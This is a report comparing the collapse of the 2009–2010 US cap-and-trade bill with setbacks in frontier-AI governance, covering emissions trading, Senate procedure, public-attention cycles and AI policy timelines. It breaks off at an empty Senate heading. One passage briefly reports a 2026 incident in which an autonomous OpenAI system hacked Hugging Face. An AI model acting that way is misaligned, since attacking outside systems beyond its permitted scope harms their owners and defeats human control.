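# The failure of US cap-and-trade in 2009–2010 as an analogy for setbacks in AI governance

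## The two episodes and the question they raise

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as Waxman-Markey after its Democratic sponsors, congressmen Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, would have set a falling limit on US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits adding up to that limit. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009 by seven votes. It was the first national climate bill to pass either chamber of Congress, according to *Learning from past climate policy failures*, by an economist who had analysed the earlier attempts. The Senate never voted on it. In December 2009 a UN summit in Copenhagen ended without the binding treaty that many governments had hoped for, and in July 2010 the Senate's leaders gave up on the bill and all its variants. In 2022 Congress passed a large climate law that used tax credits and subsidies, with no cap. From 2025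 a new president and a new Congress undid much of that law.

AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements and company rules that affect how people build and use AI, has followed a course that looks roughly similar. During 2023 the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) went from a specialist worry to a matter for heads of government. By early 2025 the US federal government had cancelled its main order on the subject and lost interest in new rules, though some states went ahead on their own. For people who wanted binding rules on frontier AI, the obvious question is whether a setback like this ends an ambition or delays it. Climate policy after 2010 is one of the few recent cases with a long enough aftermath to examine. But it is only one case, and AI changes much faster than the climate does, so how much we can conclude from it is a separate question.

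Most published comparisons between AI and climate change cover climate politics as a whole. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, is typical. It runs from the first scientific concern in the 1950s to the climate law of 2022, recommends patience and the slow building of organisations, and gives cap-and-trade a single sentence, about loopholes in existing schemes. Few writers on AI look closely at 2009 and 2010. The people who have studied those two years in detail, such as the political scientist Theda Skocpol in *Naming the Problem* (2013), were writing about climate and had no reason to discuss AI. A fifty-year view makes persistence seem effective, but it leaves out what happened to the aim in the years just after the defeat, which is what someone who has just lost most wants to know.

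### How cap-and-trade works

A government that wants less pollution can either tell each plant how much to cut or put a tax on every ton emitted. Under cap-and-trade, it limits the plants' total emissions and lets them decide among themselves who makes the cuts.

The US Environmental Protection Agency runs several programs of this kind, and its *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?* lays out the steps. The government sets a cap on total emissions, often one that falls over time. It then issues allowances that add up to the cap, each permitting one ton of emissions. It may give them to firms for free or auction them. A firm can use an allowance, sell it or bank it for a later year. Firms must measure and report their emissions, and at the end of each period they must hold enough allowances to cover them. A firm that falls short faces an automatic penalty. In the agency's Acid Rain Program,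 which caps sulfur dioxide from power plants, a plant that falls short pays a fine for each missing ton and also gives up the same number of allowances from a future period.

Suppose two plants emit 100 tons each and the government wants 60 tons cut, which leaves a cap of 140. Cutting a ton costs $10 at the first plant and $50 at the second. If the government orders each plant to cut 30 tons, the first spends $300 and the second $1,500, for a total of $1,800.

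Now let the government hand each plant 70 allowances and permit trade. The first plant can cut all 60 tons for $600. It then emits 40 tons and has 30 allowances to spare. The second plant goes on emitting 100 tons and needs 30 more allowances than it has. Any price between $10 and $50 suits both of them. At $30, for instance, the second plant pays $900 for the 30 allowances and avoids $1,500 of cutting, while the first takes in $900 against its costs of $600 and comes out $300 ahead. The air is exactly as clean as under equal cuts, and the cutting has cost $600 instead of $1,800. (The $900 is no extra cost to the pair, since it only moves from one to the other.)

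The government does not simply order the first plant to cut 60 tons because regulators seldom know how much it costs each plant to cut emissions, and the plants have every reason to exaggerate the cost. With trading, the government needs to know only the total it wants.

Real costs also rise as cuts get deeper, so one plant rarely makes all the cuts. *Cap and Trade*, from the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, allows for this in its example. A power plant and a factory together emit 900 tons and must get down to 600. If each has to come down to 300 tons, the total cost is $6,000, because the power plant has to make some expensive cuts. With trading, the factory cuts 200 tons, the power plant cuts 100, and the total cost is $4,500. The saving is smaller than in the two-plant case above, and probably closer to what a working market would give. Wagner and Keohane (2010) make the same case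 in *Cap and trade 101*, using two utilities with costs of $5 and $40 a ton and a market price of $20. The first earns $15 on each extra ton it cuts, and the second saves $20 on each ton it covers with a permit instead of cutting. Their leaflet reads as advocacy, and they wrote it for the Environmental Defense Fund, which was lobbying for the Senate to act that summer.

If the government auctions the allowances, the plant that can cut emissions more cheaply still makes the cuts, but both plants pay the government for every ton they still emit. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions notes that the way allowances are first distributed generally does not change how much pollution falls. But it does change who pays, so free allowances are very valuable to whoever receives them, and the drafters of a bill can offer them in exchange for support.

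A cap also fixes how many tons firms can emit but leaves the price uncertain, whereas a tax fixes the price and leaves emissions uncertain. Some cap designs add a "safety valve" that issues extra allowances when the price goes too high, which lets emissions exceed the original cap.

Supporters in 2009 could point to a working precedent. The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, had met its targets at roughly half the cost of traditional regulation by the same Center's account, with a staff of about 50. Waxman-Markey applied the idea on a far larger scale. According to CBO's *Annual Estimates of the Loss in Households' Purchasing Power Under H.R. 2454*, a letter from Congress's budget office on the bill as the House passed it, the bill would have set a cap for every year from 2012 to 2050. Producers and importers of petroleum fuels, natural gas distributors and large electricity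 generators would have needed allowances. Few households would have needed allowances themselves, but nearly all would have borne some of the cost through fuel or power bills.

### The filibuster and reconciliation

The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, a bill can reach a final vote only after debate ends, and if any senator objects, ending debate takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. A group of 41 can therefore block a bill that the other 59 support, a tactic called the filibuster. The minority can now usually do this by withholding its votes, without the long speeches that made the filibuster famous.

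The threshold for ending Senate debate has fallen over time. The Senate had no formal way to cut off debate until 1917, when it adopted a rule that required two thirds of those voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*. It lowered the threshold to the present three fifths in 1975, and to a simple majority for nominations during the 2010s, which left the filibuster in place only for legislation. The legislative filibuster may also end. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported that in August 2026 President Trump was pressing Senate Republicans to abolish it so that they could pass a voter identification bill, and that some senators were putting their positions in writing.

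A climate bill needed 60 Senate votes in 2010, and by Skocpol's account no version ever came close. AI legislation faces the same threshold. The morning after the November 2026 midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, in which case a law on frontier AI would need four Republican votes as well as the president's signature.

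Reconciliation is one important way around the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. It is a procedure for bringing tax and spending laws into line with the budget, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* describes it in two stages. The House and Senate first agree on a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by stated amounts. The committees then write the changes, which go to the floor as a bill. Senate debate is limited to 20 hours, so nobody needs 60 votes to end it, and a simple majority can pass the bill. Since 1980 Congress has taken up 29 such bills and enacted 24.

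This route limits what the bill may contain. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget. The two most relevant of the rule's six tests cover provisions that change neither spending nor revenue, and provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. If the objection stands, the Senate strikes the provision and keeps the rest of the bill. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, reviews a draft with senators' staff, and much of the doubtful material is removed before the debate begins.

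A tax credit for wind power easily passes these tests. A rule that requires a company to test an AI model before releasing it very likely fails them, since any effect on the budget would be incidental. An emissions cap falls between the two, because auctioning allowances raises revenue but the limit itself is regulation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the recent laws passed this way, including the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the large climate law, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, which cut it back.

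### Climate policy from 2006 to 2026

In the list below, USCAP is the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups whose design the 2009 bill drew on. For events from USCAP's launch to the 2010 elections, the list follows Skocpol's account.

- **May 2006:** *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary about Al Gore's lectures on global warming, opened in US cinemas.
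- **October 2006:** The economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government which found that unchecked warming would cost far more than preventing it.
- **2007:** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, called the warming of the climate system unequivocal.
- **2007:** USCAP launched its campaign for a federal cap-and-trade law.
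- **November 2008:** Barack Obama won the presidency after a campaign in which both he and his Republican opponent, John McCain, supported cap-and-trade.
- **15 January 2009:** USCAP published its blueprint for a bill.
- **26 June 2009:** The House passed Waxman-Markey by 219 votes to 212.
- **December 2009:** The Copenhagen summit closed with a short political accord and no binding treaty.
- **July 2010:** Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, abandoned the effort for want of 60 votes.
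- **November 2010:** Democrats lost the House.
- **December 2015:** Almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement, a system of pledge and review in which each sets its own target and reports on it, with no penalty for missing it.
- **August 2022:** Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act through reconciliation.
- **January 2025:** President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement for the second time.
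- **July 2025:** The One Big Beautiful Bill Act ended or shortened many of the 2022 tax credits.
- **February 2026:** The EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which its climate rules for vehicles rested.

### AI governance from 2023 to 2026

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone cites an international series of meetings as the best illustration of how fast interest can fade. The "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had become the "AI Action Summit" by 2025.

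- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- **May 2023:** Hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.
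- **1–2 November 2023:** Governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration on frontier AI risks at Bletchley Park in England.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.
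- **February 2025:** Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53, which from January 2026 required large developers to publish their safety frameworks.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers, and Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
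- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on self-regulation described by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as the Associated Press reported in *Democrats win House, take control of Congress* (2026).

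### Ended, delayed, or returned in another form

To judge what happened to an ambition after a defeat, we have to distinguish the aim from the instrument. In the climate case, the aim was to reduce US emissions, and cap-and-trade was an instrument for doing so. In the AI case, the aim is roughly to prevent serious harm from frontier models, and the instruments on offer have included licences, compulsory testing, legal liability, published safety plans and voluntary promises.

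A setback has *ended* an ambition if people drop the aim. Signs of this are that legislators stop proposing anything directed at it, the organisations behind it close or turn to other work, and donors leave. None of these is conclusive by itself. A few quiet years in a hostile Congress are weak evidence, because people don't spend much effort on bills that cannot pass. Better evidence comes when a policy window opens, meaning that a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. If nobody tries to use the window for the old aim, people have probably dropped it.

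A setback has *delayed* the ambition if the same policy passes later. For climate, this would mean a national cap with tradable allowances, though not necessarily with Waxman-Markey's numbers. For AI, it would mean a law containing the sort of duties advocates sought in 2023 and 2024. A delay can still do harm, since a law passed ten years late does nothing about what happened in those ten years.

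The ambition has *returned in another form* if people later pursue the same aim with a different instrument. This is the easiest outcome to claim but the hardest to establish, because it requires both some continuity of purpose and an effect on what the original policy was meant to change. Continuity can be traced through the people and groups involved and the reasons they gave. The effect of a climate law can be measured, at least in principle, in tons of emissions avoided. There is no agreed unit for AI, and a new policy can keep the old one's name while doing very little.

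California's SB 53 is a borderline case. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed a year earlier, and both concern the largest developers. But SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, while the vetoed bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. On these definitions, SB 53 is a return of regulation in a different and weaker form. The White House accord is harder to classify. According to Basu, it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, but leaves the companies to police themselves. It counts as a return of regulation if an auditor's finding ever stops a company from doing something it wanted to do, and the accord's one-page text doesn't show whether that will happen.

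The distinction matters in practice for anyone on the losing side. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests drafting rules that are out of reach today so that they are ready when interest revives. That is good advice if the setback is a delay. She also suggests looking for measures that reduce AI risk and genuinely serve another goal a government already has, such as defence against cyberattacks. This makes more sense if the aim can only come back in a different form. She recommends doing both and also trying to raise political interest directly. People with limited staff and money would have to decide how much of each to do, and to decide that they need some view of which outcome is more likely.

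Early verdicts on the cap-and-trade failure are a poor guide. Skocpol, writing in January 2013, called the end of the Senate talks "a watershed not an interruption". She was sure reformers would try again but doubted they could resume with another bargain among insiders. In this report's terms, she expected neither an ending nor a simple delay. But she also thought any eventual answer had to include a law capping carbon, and the law that came nine years later had no cap. An observer in 2023 could have called the ambition restored, but one in 2026, after the repeals, would have had to partly retract that judgment.

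The aftermath of the AI setback has been much shorter. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, less than two years before the midterms of November 2026. The same interval after Reid gave up on cap-and-trade in July 2010 ends in the spring of 2012. At that point Mitt Romney was winning the Republican nomination while questioning whether human activity contributes to global warming, and hardly anyone could have predicted what the 2022 climate law would look like.

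## How political attention to climate rose after 2006 and fell again

Americans' worry about global warming peaked in the spring of 2007, more than two years before the House passed Waxman-Markey. By the spring of 2010, a few months before the Senate gave up on the bill, the share who worried a great deal had fallen by about a third. The bill's supporters were asking for votes on a problem that fewer voters felt strongly about. Governments' interest in AI safety also rose quickly in 2023 and had faded by early 2025, so it matters for AI whether attention to alarming issues usually fades this way or whether the decline was particular to climate.

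### Two accounts of attention

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public attention to most American domestic problems follows a cycle, which reflects growing interest and then boredom more than any change in the problem itself. He divided it into five stages:

1. Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
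2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are euphorically confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. Part of the difficulty is that the arrangements behind the problem benefit someone, often millions of people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but their owners value the mobility.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others are simply bored. By then a newer problem is usually causing alarm.
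5. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm usually survive, and the issue gets more attention on average than it did before the public discovered it.

Downs expected this of only some problems. The likely ones hurt a minority of people (usually under 15% of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting, or no longer are. Climate change in 2007 fitted this description fairly well. Nearly all Americans burned fossil fuels, and even in a March 2008 Gallup poll, only 40% expected warming to threaten their way of life within their lifetimes.

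The political scientist John Kingdon gave a different account in 1984, based on the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that he rejected the textbook order in which officials notice a problem, compare solutions and choose the best. He pictured problems, solutions and politics as three separate streams. Attention shifts abruptly between problems, sometimes after a striking event. Solutions develop slowly, as researchers, congressional staff and interest groups circulate proposals for years and remove whatever looks unworkable or too expensive. The politics change with elections, the balance of power in Congress and officials' sense of the national mood. A major law becomes possible only when a problem has attention, a workable solution is ready and the politics are favorable, all at the same time. Most of these policy windows close before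 anyone uses them.

The two accounts lead to different advice. If Downs is right, advocates should push hardest while the public is alarmed, and try to secure an agency or programme that will outlast the alarm. If Kingdon is right, they should have a proposal ready long before, because there is seldom time to write a good one once people are paying attention. They may also have to wait for an election.

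Kingdon's scheme is hard to refute because we often learn that a solution was "viable" or the politics "favourable" only from the fact that a law passed. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether scholars can measure such a flexible metaphor, even though researchers meaningfully applied it 311 times between 2000 and 2014. Downs's cycle is easier to test because it predicts an order of events that we can check against polls.

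### Public worry from 2004 to 2011

Gallup (2025) has asked Americans since 1989 how much they personally worry about global warming. It also asks whether the news exaggerates its seriousness. The table gives the March results for both questions.

| Year | Worry a great deal | Say the news exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 26% | 38% |
| 2005 | not asked | 31% |
| 2006 | 36% | 30% |
| 2007 | 41% | 33% |
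| 2008 | 37% | 35% |
| 2009 | 34% | 41% |
| 2010 | 28% | 48% |
| 2011 | 25% | 43% |

Each poll has a margin of error of three or four points, so most year-to-year changes mean little, but the rise from 2004 to 2007 and the fall to 2011 are too large to be noise.

The rise looks smaller over a longer period, though. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming had been 35% in 1989 and 40% in 2000, so the 2007 peak barely exceeded an earlier one, and the climb began from an unusually low point. Gallup's *Little Increase in Americans' Global Warming Worries* (2008) concluded that worry had shown no consistent upward trend in nearly two decades, despite the enormous recent attention to the subject. The share of people who thought the effects of warming had already begun did grow.

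Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* also explains less of the rise than people often suppose. It opened in May 2006, and ten of the fifteen points came before mid-March of that year. Gallup has listed the film among the likely reasons for higher concern, and it may well have contributed to the last five points.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem, policy and politics streams did not align. Public alarm about climate change peaked in 2007, before Obama's election opened a policy window. USCAP published its blueprint only in January 2009, the month he took office. By March 2009, worry had fallen to 34%, and four in ten Americans thought the news exaggerated the problem.

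The earlier alarm still helped make a carbon cap a respectable position by 2008, when both parties' presidential nominees supported one. The House later passed its bill even though public worry was well below its peak. This fits poorly with a simple reading of Downs, in which a law must pass while the public is excited or not pass at all. Politicians can act on promises they made when an issue was popular. Public support can also outlast attention. Resources for the Future, a research institute, reviewed a decade of polls after the first environmental wave of around 1970 and found that pollution had largely vanished from people's answers about the country's biggest problems, yet support for environmental protection had lasted.

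### What moved public concern

Gallup's annual question is too infrequent to tell us much about causes. Other pollsters asked about climate more often, but they worded their questions differently, so their results can't be compared directly. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, solved this with a technique that the political scientist James Stimson had devised to measure the public mood. The technique compares answers to each question only with answers to the same question at other times, then combines the trends the questions share into one index. They used 74 surveys, with 84,086 respondents by Live Science's count, to estimate public concern for every quarter from January 2002 to December 2010.

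They then tested which of five factors were associated with changes in the index: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, the positions of political leaders, and campaigning by advocates and their opponents. They also accounted for economic conditions and war casualties. The positions of leaders, which researchers call "elite cues", mattered most. Skocpol writes that concern fell when Republicans in Congress voted and argued against environmental bills, and rose when Democrats spoke about the threat. Extreme weather had no measurable effect, and scientific information had very little. Media coverage mattered, but the amount of coverage depended largely on what politicians were doing and on the economy.

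It is less clear how much the economy mattered. Skocpol, summarising this work, calls the effects of economic trends and war casualties modest, but Brulle and his co-authors rank economic conditions alongside elite cues as the largest influences. Gallup's questions about other environmental problems provide a little more evidence. Between March 2007 and March 2009, the share of people who worried a great deal about global warming fell seven points, while the shares for air pollution and drinking water each moved by one point. Between March 2009 and March 2011, all three fell by eight or nine points. The early decline was therefore specific to climate, as one would expect if a political fight over climate caused it. The later decline affected environmental worries generally, which hard times explain more naturally, although the recession was already more than a year old by March 2009.

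The statistical results also deserve some caution, because nine years of quarterly figures make only 36 data points, which is few for separating this many causes. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's level of public concern to their model, none of their explanations remained statistically significant. They give respectable technical reasons for leaving that term out, but a finding that depends on this choice is not very firm. Politicians also read polls, so some of the influence probably runs from public concern to politicians.

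The null result for weather may not hold in every period. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* covers three later years, 2012, 2016 and 2017, in which solid majorities of Americans reported an unusually warm winter. Each time, the share who worried a great deal was at least five points higher than the year before. These are only three cases, and the 2017 rise came just after Donald Trump first took office, which could have raised worry among his opponents whatever the weather. Still, people may respond to an unusual winter where they live even if a national index of extremes doesn't register it.

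The result about scientific information is probably the most useful for anyone trying to raise concern. Environmental groups had put great effort into explaining the science. Brulle and Jenkins wrote in their short summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that communication focused only on education was unlikely to create sustained support, and that communication had to be part of a broader political strategy.

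### Television and the turn of 2007

Most voters hear politicians through the media, so the content of the coverage may matter even if the amount does not. *Stories of Climate Change* (Mayer 2012) sorted a decade of coverage on six American television networks into six kinds of story. "Climate Tragedy" stories resembled Gore's film, with scientists as heroes warning of disaster. "Denialist Conspiracy" stories exposed corporate money behind doubts about the science. "Hoax" stories portrayed climate scientists as wrong or corrupt, and "Don't Kill the Goose" stories warned that regulation would wreck the economy. "He Said, She Said" stories presented the science as disputed, while "Policy Game" stories covered the politics as a horse race, usually a futile one.

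Fox News ran 39 climate stories in 2006 and 190 in 2007. Mayer examined the coverage of February 2007 day by day. That month, the IPCC's report received blanket coverage, Gore's nomination for the Nobel Peace Prize became public, and his film won an Academy Award. Fox also shifted towards scepticism that month. Skocpol thinks Mayer's evidence strongly suggests that television executives made a deliberate decision. A separate study of cable airtime in 2007 and 2008, described in The Wilson Quarterly's *Climate Patterns*, found that attacks on the mainstream scientific view featured in 60% of Fox's time on global warming, and that only 20% of that time reflected the mainstream view. More than 70% of segments on CNN and MSNBC reflected it.

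It is unclear whether Fox turned its viewers against climate policy. The timing fits, since Skocpol finds that scepticism grew fastest between 2006 and 2008 among Republicans, who overlap heavily with Fox's audience. But, as she acknowledges, researchers usually cannot tell whether a channel shapes its viewers' beliefs or reflects them. Republican politicians were also hardening their position in those years, and viewers could have followed them with or without Fox. Skocpol's own chart is coarse, because it groups together every kind of story except Climate Tragedy, so a report exposing paid denial counts the same as one calling the science a hoax.

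The size of the decline in concern is another reason to doubt that a change in Fox's editorial line in one month could account for most of it by itself. Among all adults, the share who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose by two percentage points between March 2007 and March 2008, then by thirteen over the next two years, when Congress was debating the cap. Gallup associates the fall in concern in 2009 and 2010 with publicity for scientists who doubted that humans cause warming, and with a controversy over climate research. Fox may have prepared its viewers to believe such stories.

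### What draws attention to AI

New capabilities set off the surge in attention to AI in 2023, without any disaster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 the following March, and the open letter calling for a pause came about a week later. People could try the product themselves, whereas nobody can observe a rise in average temperature firsthand. This makes AI a poor fit for Downs's conditions. He expected the public to tire of unexciting problems, and AI companies release something new every few months.

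But governments can be interested in AI without being interested in making it safe. A striking new model can lead one government to decide that it needs rules and another to decide that it must not fall behind. Whittlestone lists a heightened sense of competition among the possible reasons policymakers lost interest in safety after 2023, along with changes of government and more urgent priorities.

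The public worries mostly about AI's effects on everyday life. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a long-time climate advocate, cites a survey by the AI company Anthropic in which 64% of respondents feared job losses. Fear of AI systems escaping human control came last, at 27%. The essay also reports that a call concerning AI's effects on children drew the loudest applause at a UN meeting on AI governance. It warns AI safety advocates against repeating a mistake of the climate movement, which for years treated everyday concerns as less important.

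Everyday concerns about electricity and water also draw people's attention to AI. In March 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, about the same as the 44% who worried a great deal about global warming in the same poll (UPI, 2026). Concern about data centers was also much more bipartisan, with 27% of Republicans worrying a great deal about them and only 6% about global warming. On a separate question about data centers, 71% of Americans were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed.

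A voter who dislikes data centers may want cheaper electricity or a quieter town, and has no particular reason to care whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. A politician can satisfy that voter without addressing frontier AI safety. But Downs observed that parts of a faded problem sometimes become attached to the problem that replaced it. Safety testing could return this way, as one section of a bill mainly about jobs, children or power prices.

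### Whether a crisis would force action

Many people who work on AI risk expect a serious incident to change the politics. Whittlestone mentions a high-profile failure or a stunning new capability as possible triggers. Climate advocates once went further, believing that a big enough disaster would make governments act.

Hurricane Sandy was a fair test of whether severe weather alone could revive the push for a carbon cap. The storm devastated parts of the East Coast in October 2012, just before a presidential election, and the New York media openly linked it to global warming. Some environmentalists said politicians would now have to take up the issue. But the share of poll respondents who worried a great deal about global warming was 30% in March 2012 and 33% a year later, a difference within the margin of error, and no climate law followed. Skocpol had predicted less than three months after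 the storm that severe weather would not be enough to revive the push.

In 2026, an autonomous OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and many people took the incident as a warning shot. *Notes from the other existential risk* compares the reaction to the one that follows extreme weather: people were shocked, then a rival explanation appeared (that it had been a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off), and then the news cycle moved on. The essay borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old arrangements. AI governance has plenty of proposals, but the essay argues that it doesn't yet have a broad movement.

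That judgment came soon after the event, and regulators work more slowly than journalists. An AI incident could also have more political effect than a hurricane, because investigators can often trace it to one system and the firm that built it, whereas nobody can say that a particular company's emissions caused Sandy. Disasters with an obvious culprit sometimes lead to laws. Congress had argued over versions of the Oil Pollution Act for more than a decade before passing it in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. This fits Kingdon's view, as Cairney and Zahariadis report it, that a striking event holds attention mainly when it confirms a worry people already had, and that attention lasts longer when policymakers know a solution exists.

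So preparation seems more useful than waiting for an incident. An incident that does little visible harm, and that a company can explain as an artefact of testing, is unlikely to prompt legislation even if a good bill is ready. A disaster that killed people would be much more likely to do so. The history of climate politics offers little evidence about that case, since it contains no comparable event with a single identifiable cause.

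### A second rise

Attention to climate later recovered. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about climate change fell to 25% in 2011, reached 45% in 2017 and has not dropped below 39% since. Downs allowed for occasional revivals, but this one has lasted nearly a decade. Almost all of the increase came from Democrats and independents, and it protected climate policy less than one might expect. In March 2025 the share was 40%, about the same as at the 2007 peak, yet Congress cut back the 2022 climate law four months later.

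Governments' attention to AI has probably already risen a second time. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI developers while federal interest was supposedly at its lowest, and the White House accord followed in September 2026. If this is a second surge, it came less than two years after Trump revoked the Biden order, whereas concern about climate change took about six years to recover.

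Public attention is harder to judge. Gallup's result on data centers is a single poll result, so it cannot show a trend, and it measures worry about the environment rather than about what the models might do. If Gallup repeats the question in March 2027, the two results will at least show whether that worry is growing.

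## How cap-and-trade passed the House and failed in the Senate

The Senate never voted on Waxman-Markey, and the number of votes each chamber required explains more of this than falling public concern does, since the House had passed the bill despite that decline. Supporters could win the last few votes they needed for a bare majority in the House by making concessions, but concessions to industry did not secure the 60 votes they needed in the Senate.

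### The blueprint and the bill

USCAP, a coalition of more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of five environmental organisations, worked out much of the design in advance. One of its leaders, Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund, had argued since 1986 that environmentalists should work with business. He had joined an electricity executive and the first President Bush's White House in backing the acid rain program, and he hoped to repeat that success with carbon. Skocpol writes that people in this camp assumed business leaders would bring Republican votes.

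In January 2009 the members published their terms in *A Blueprint for Legislative Action*, which called for US emissions to fall to 80–86% of the 2005 level by 2020 and to 20% by 2050. The 2020 target was a range because the members had not agreed on one figure, and each could lobby for its own choice within it.

The plan also relied heavily on offsets, credits that a firm can buy when someone outside the cap, such as a farmer or forest owner, cuts emissions. Firms could have used 2 billion tons of offsets a year at first and possibly 3 billion later, compared with total US emissions of about 7 billion tons in 2005. They could therefore have met the whole 2020 target with offsets if enough genuine ones had existed.

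The members expected the allowances to be worth trillions of dollars over the life of the program. They recommended giving many away at first and then phasing out the free share. Perhaps 40% of the value would go to local electricity and gas utilities, because state regulators could make those companies pass it on to their customers.

Waxman and Markey stayed close to this plan. According to the EPA's analysis of their bill, covered emissions would have fallen 17% below the 2005 level by 2020, the midpoint of USCAP's range, and 83% below it by 2050. Firms could have saved unused allowances indefinitely, or borrowed from the following year's without penalty. Obama had wanted the government to auction every allowance. Under the bill, the government would have sold only 17% of them in 2020 and given away the rest, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Estimated Costs to Households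 From the Cap-and-Trade Provisions of H.R. 2454* (2009). By 2035 it would have been selling about 70%.

Some environmentalists saw the free allowances as a gift to polluters. *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (Inside Climate News, 2009) quoted the president of Friends of the Earth, who said lobbyists for oil, coal, agribusiness and Wall Street had "neutered" the bill. The economist Robert Stavins defended the allowances in *The wonderful politics of cap and trade* (Grist). He argued that legislators can trade allowances for support without changing the cap, but that bargaining over a carbon tax is likely to exempt whole industries and so increase pollution.

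Stavins also calculated that only about 17% of the allowances' value from 2012 to 2050 would end up with private industry. The Congressional Budget Office, looking at 2020 alone, put the share for businesses at roughly half. Most of the difference comes from how they classified the allowances given to utilities. The budget office counted the value that utilities would pass on to shops and factories as going to business, while Stavins counted everything that went through the utilities as going to consumers. Without that item, the budget office's figure drops to about 21%. The bill was therefore less of a giveaway than its critics thought, though Stavins's classification is questionable because it treats industrial electricity users, such as steelmakers, as consumers.

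Stavins admitted that some industries and some coal-fired power plants would have received more allowances the more they produced, which subsidizes production and makes the cap more expensive to meet. His argument also covers only allowances, and the sponsors made other concessions. They weakened the bill's renewable electricity requirement so much that it might have led to less wind and solar power than no requirement at all, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists study reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Compromise shaped climate bill*.

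### What it would have cost, and who voted for it

The budget office estimated that the program would cost the average household $175 a year by 2020, measured at 2010 incomes. The gross cost was $890 per household, nearly all of it the price of allowances and offsets, but the value of the allowances goes to someone. Of about $110 billion in total gross costs, some $85 billion would have returned to American households through rebates, lower utility bills, wages and returns on shares. A few smaller items brought the net cost down to $22 billion.

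The poorest fifth of households would have gained about $40 a year on average, while the middle fifth would have lost about $235. The EPA's estimate was lower than the budget office's, at $80 to $111 per household, according to CBPP's *New EPA and CBO estimates refute claims that House climate bill would impose large costs*. Opponents told voters that a family might pay up to $3,100 more a year for gas and electricity, which is nearly eighteen times the budget office's net figure and more than three times its gross figure.

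Still, a national average did little to reassure House members from coal districts. The budget office's estimate left out the losses of workers whose jobs would disappear as the economy moved away from fossil fuels, and the office expected those losses to fall on relatively few households and their communities. (The estimate also left out the benefits of slowing climate change.) Members from those communities wanted something specific in return for their votes.

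The bill's sponsors, Waxman and Markey, won enough votes in the House by making deals with wavering members. Roll Call's *House Narrowly Passes Landmark Climate Bill* (2009) credits two deals in particular. The sponsors reached one in committee with Rick Boucher, a Democrat from the Virginia coalfields, and the other in the final week with Collin Peterson, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Agriculture Committee. They won over other members with smaller promises on trade and on the regulation of the carbon market. The White House also helped round up votes, and an aide to Markey later said the bill would not have passed without that help.

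The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June 2009 (Skocpol's report misprints the date as 29 June). *Climate bill* (Allen, 2009) reports that 44 Democrats voted against it and eight Republicans voted for it. If four supporters had switched sides, it would have failed. Although Democrats had a large majority in the House, their votes alone would not have passed it.

### Counting to 60 in the Senate

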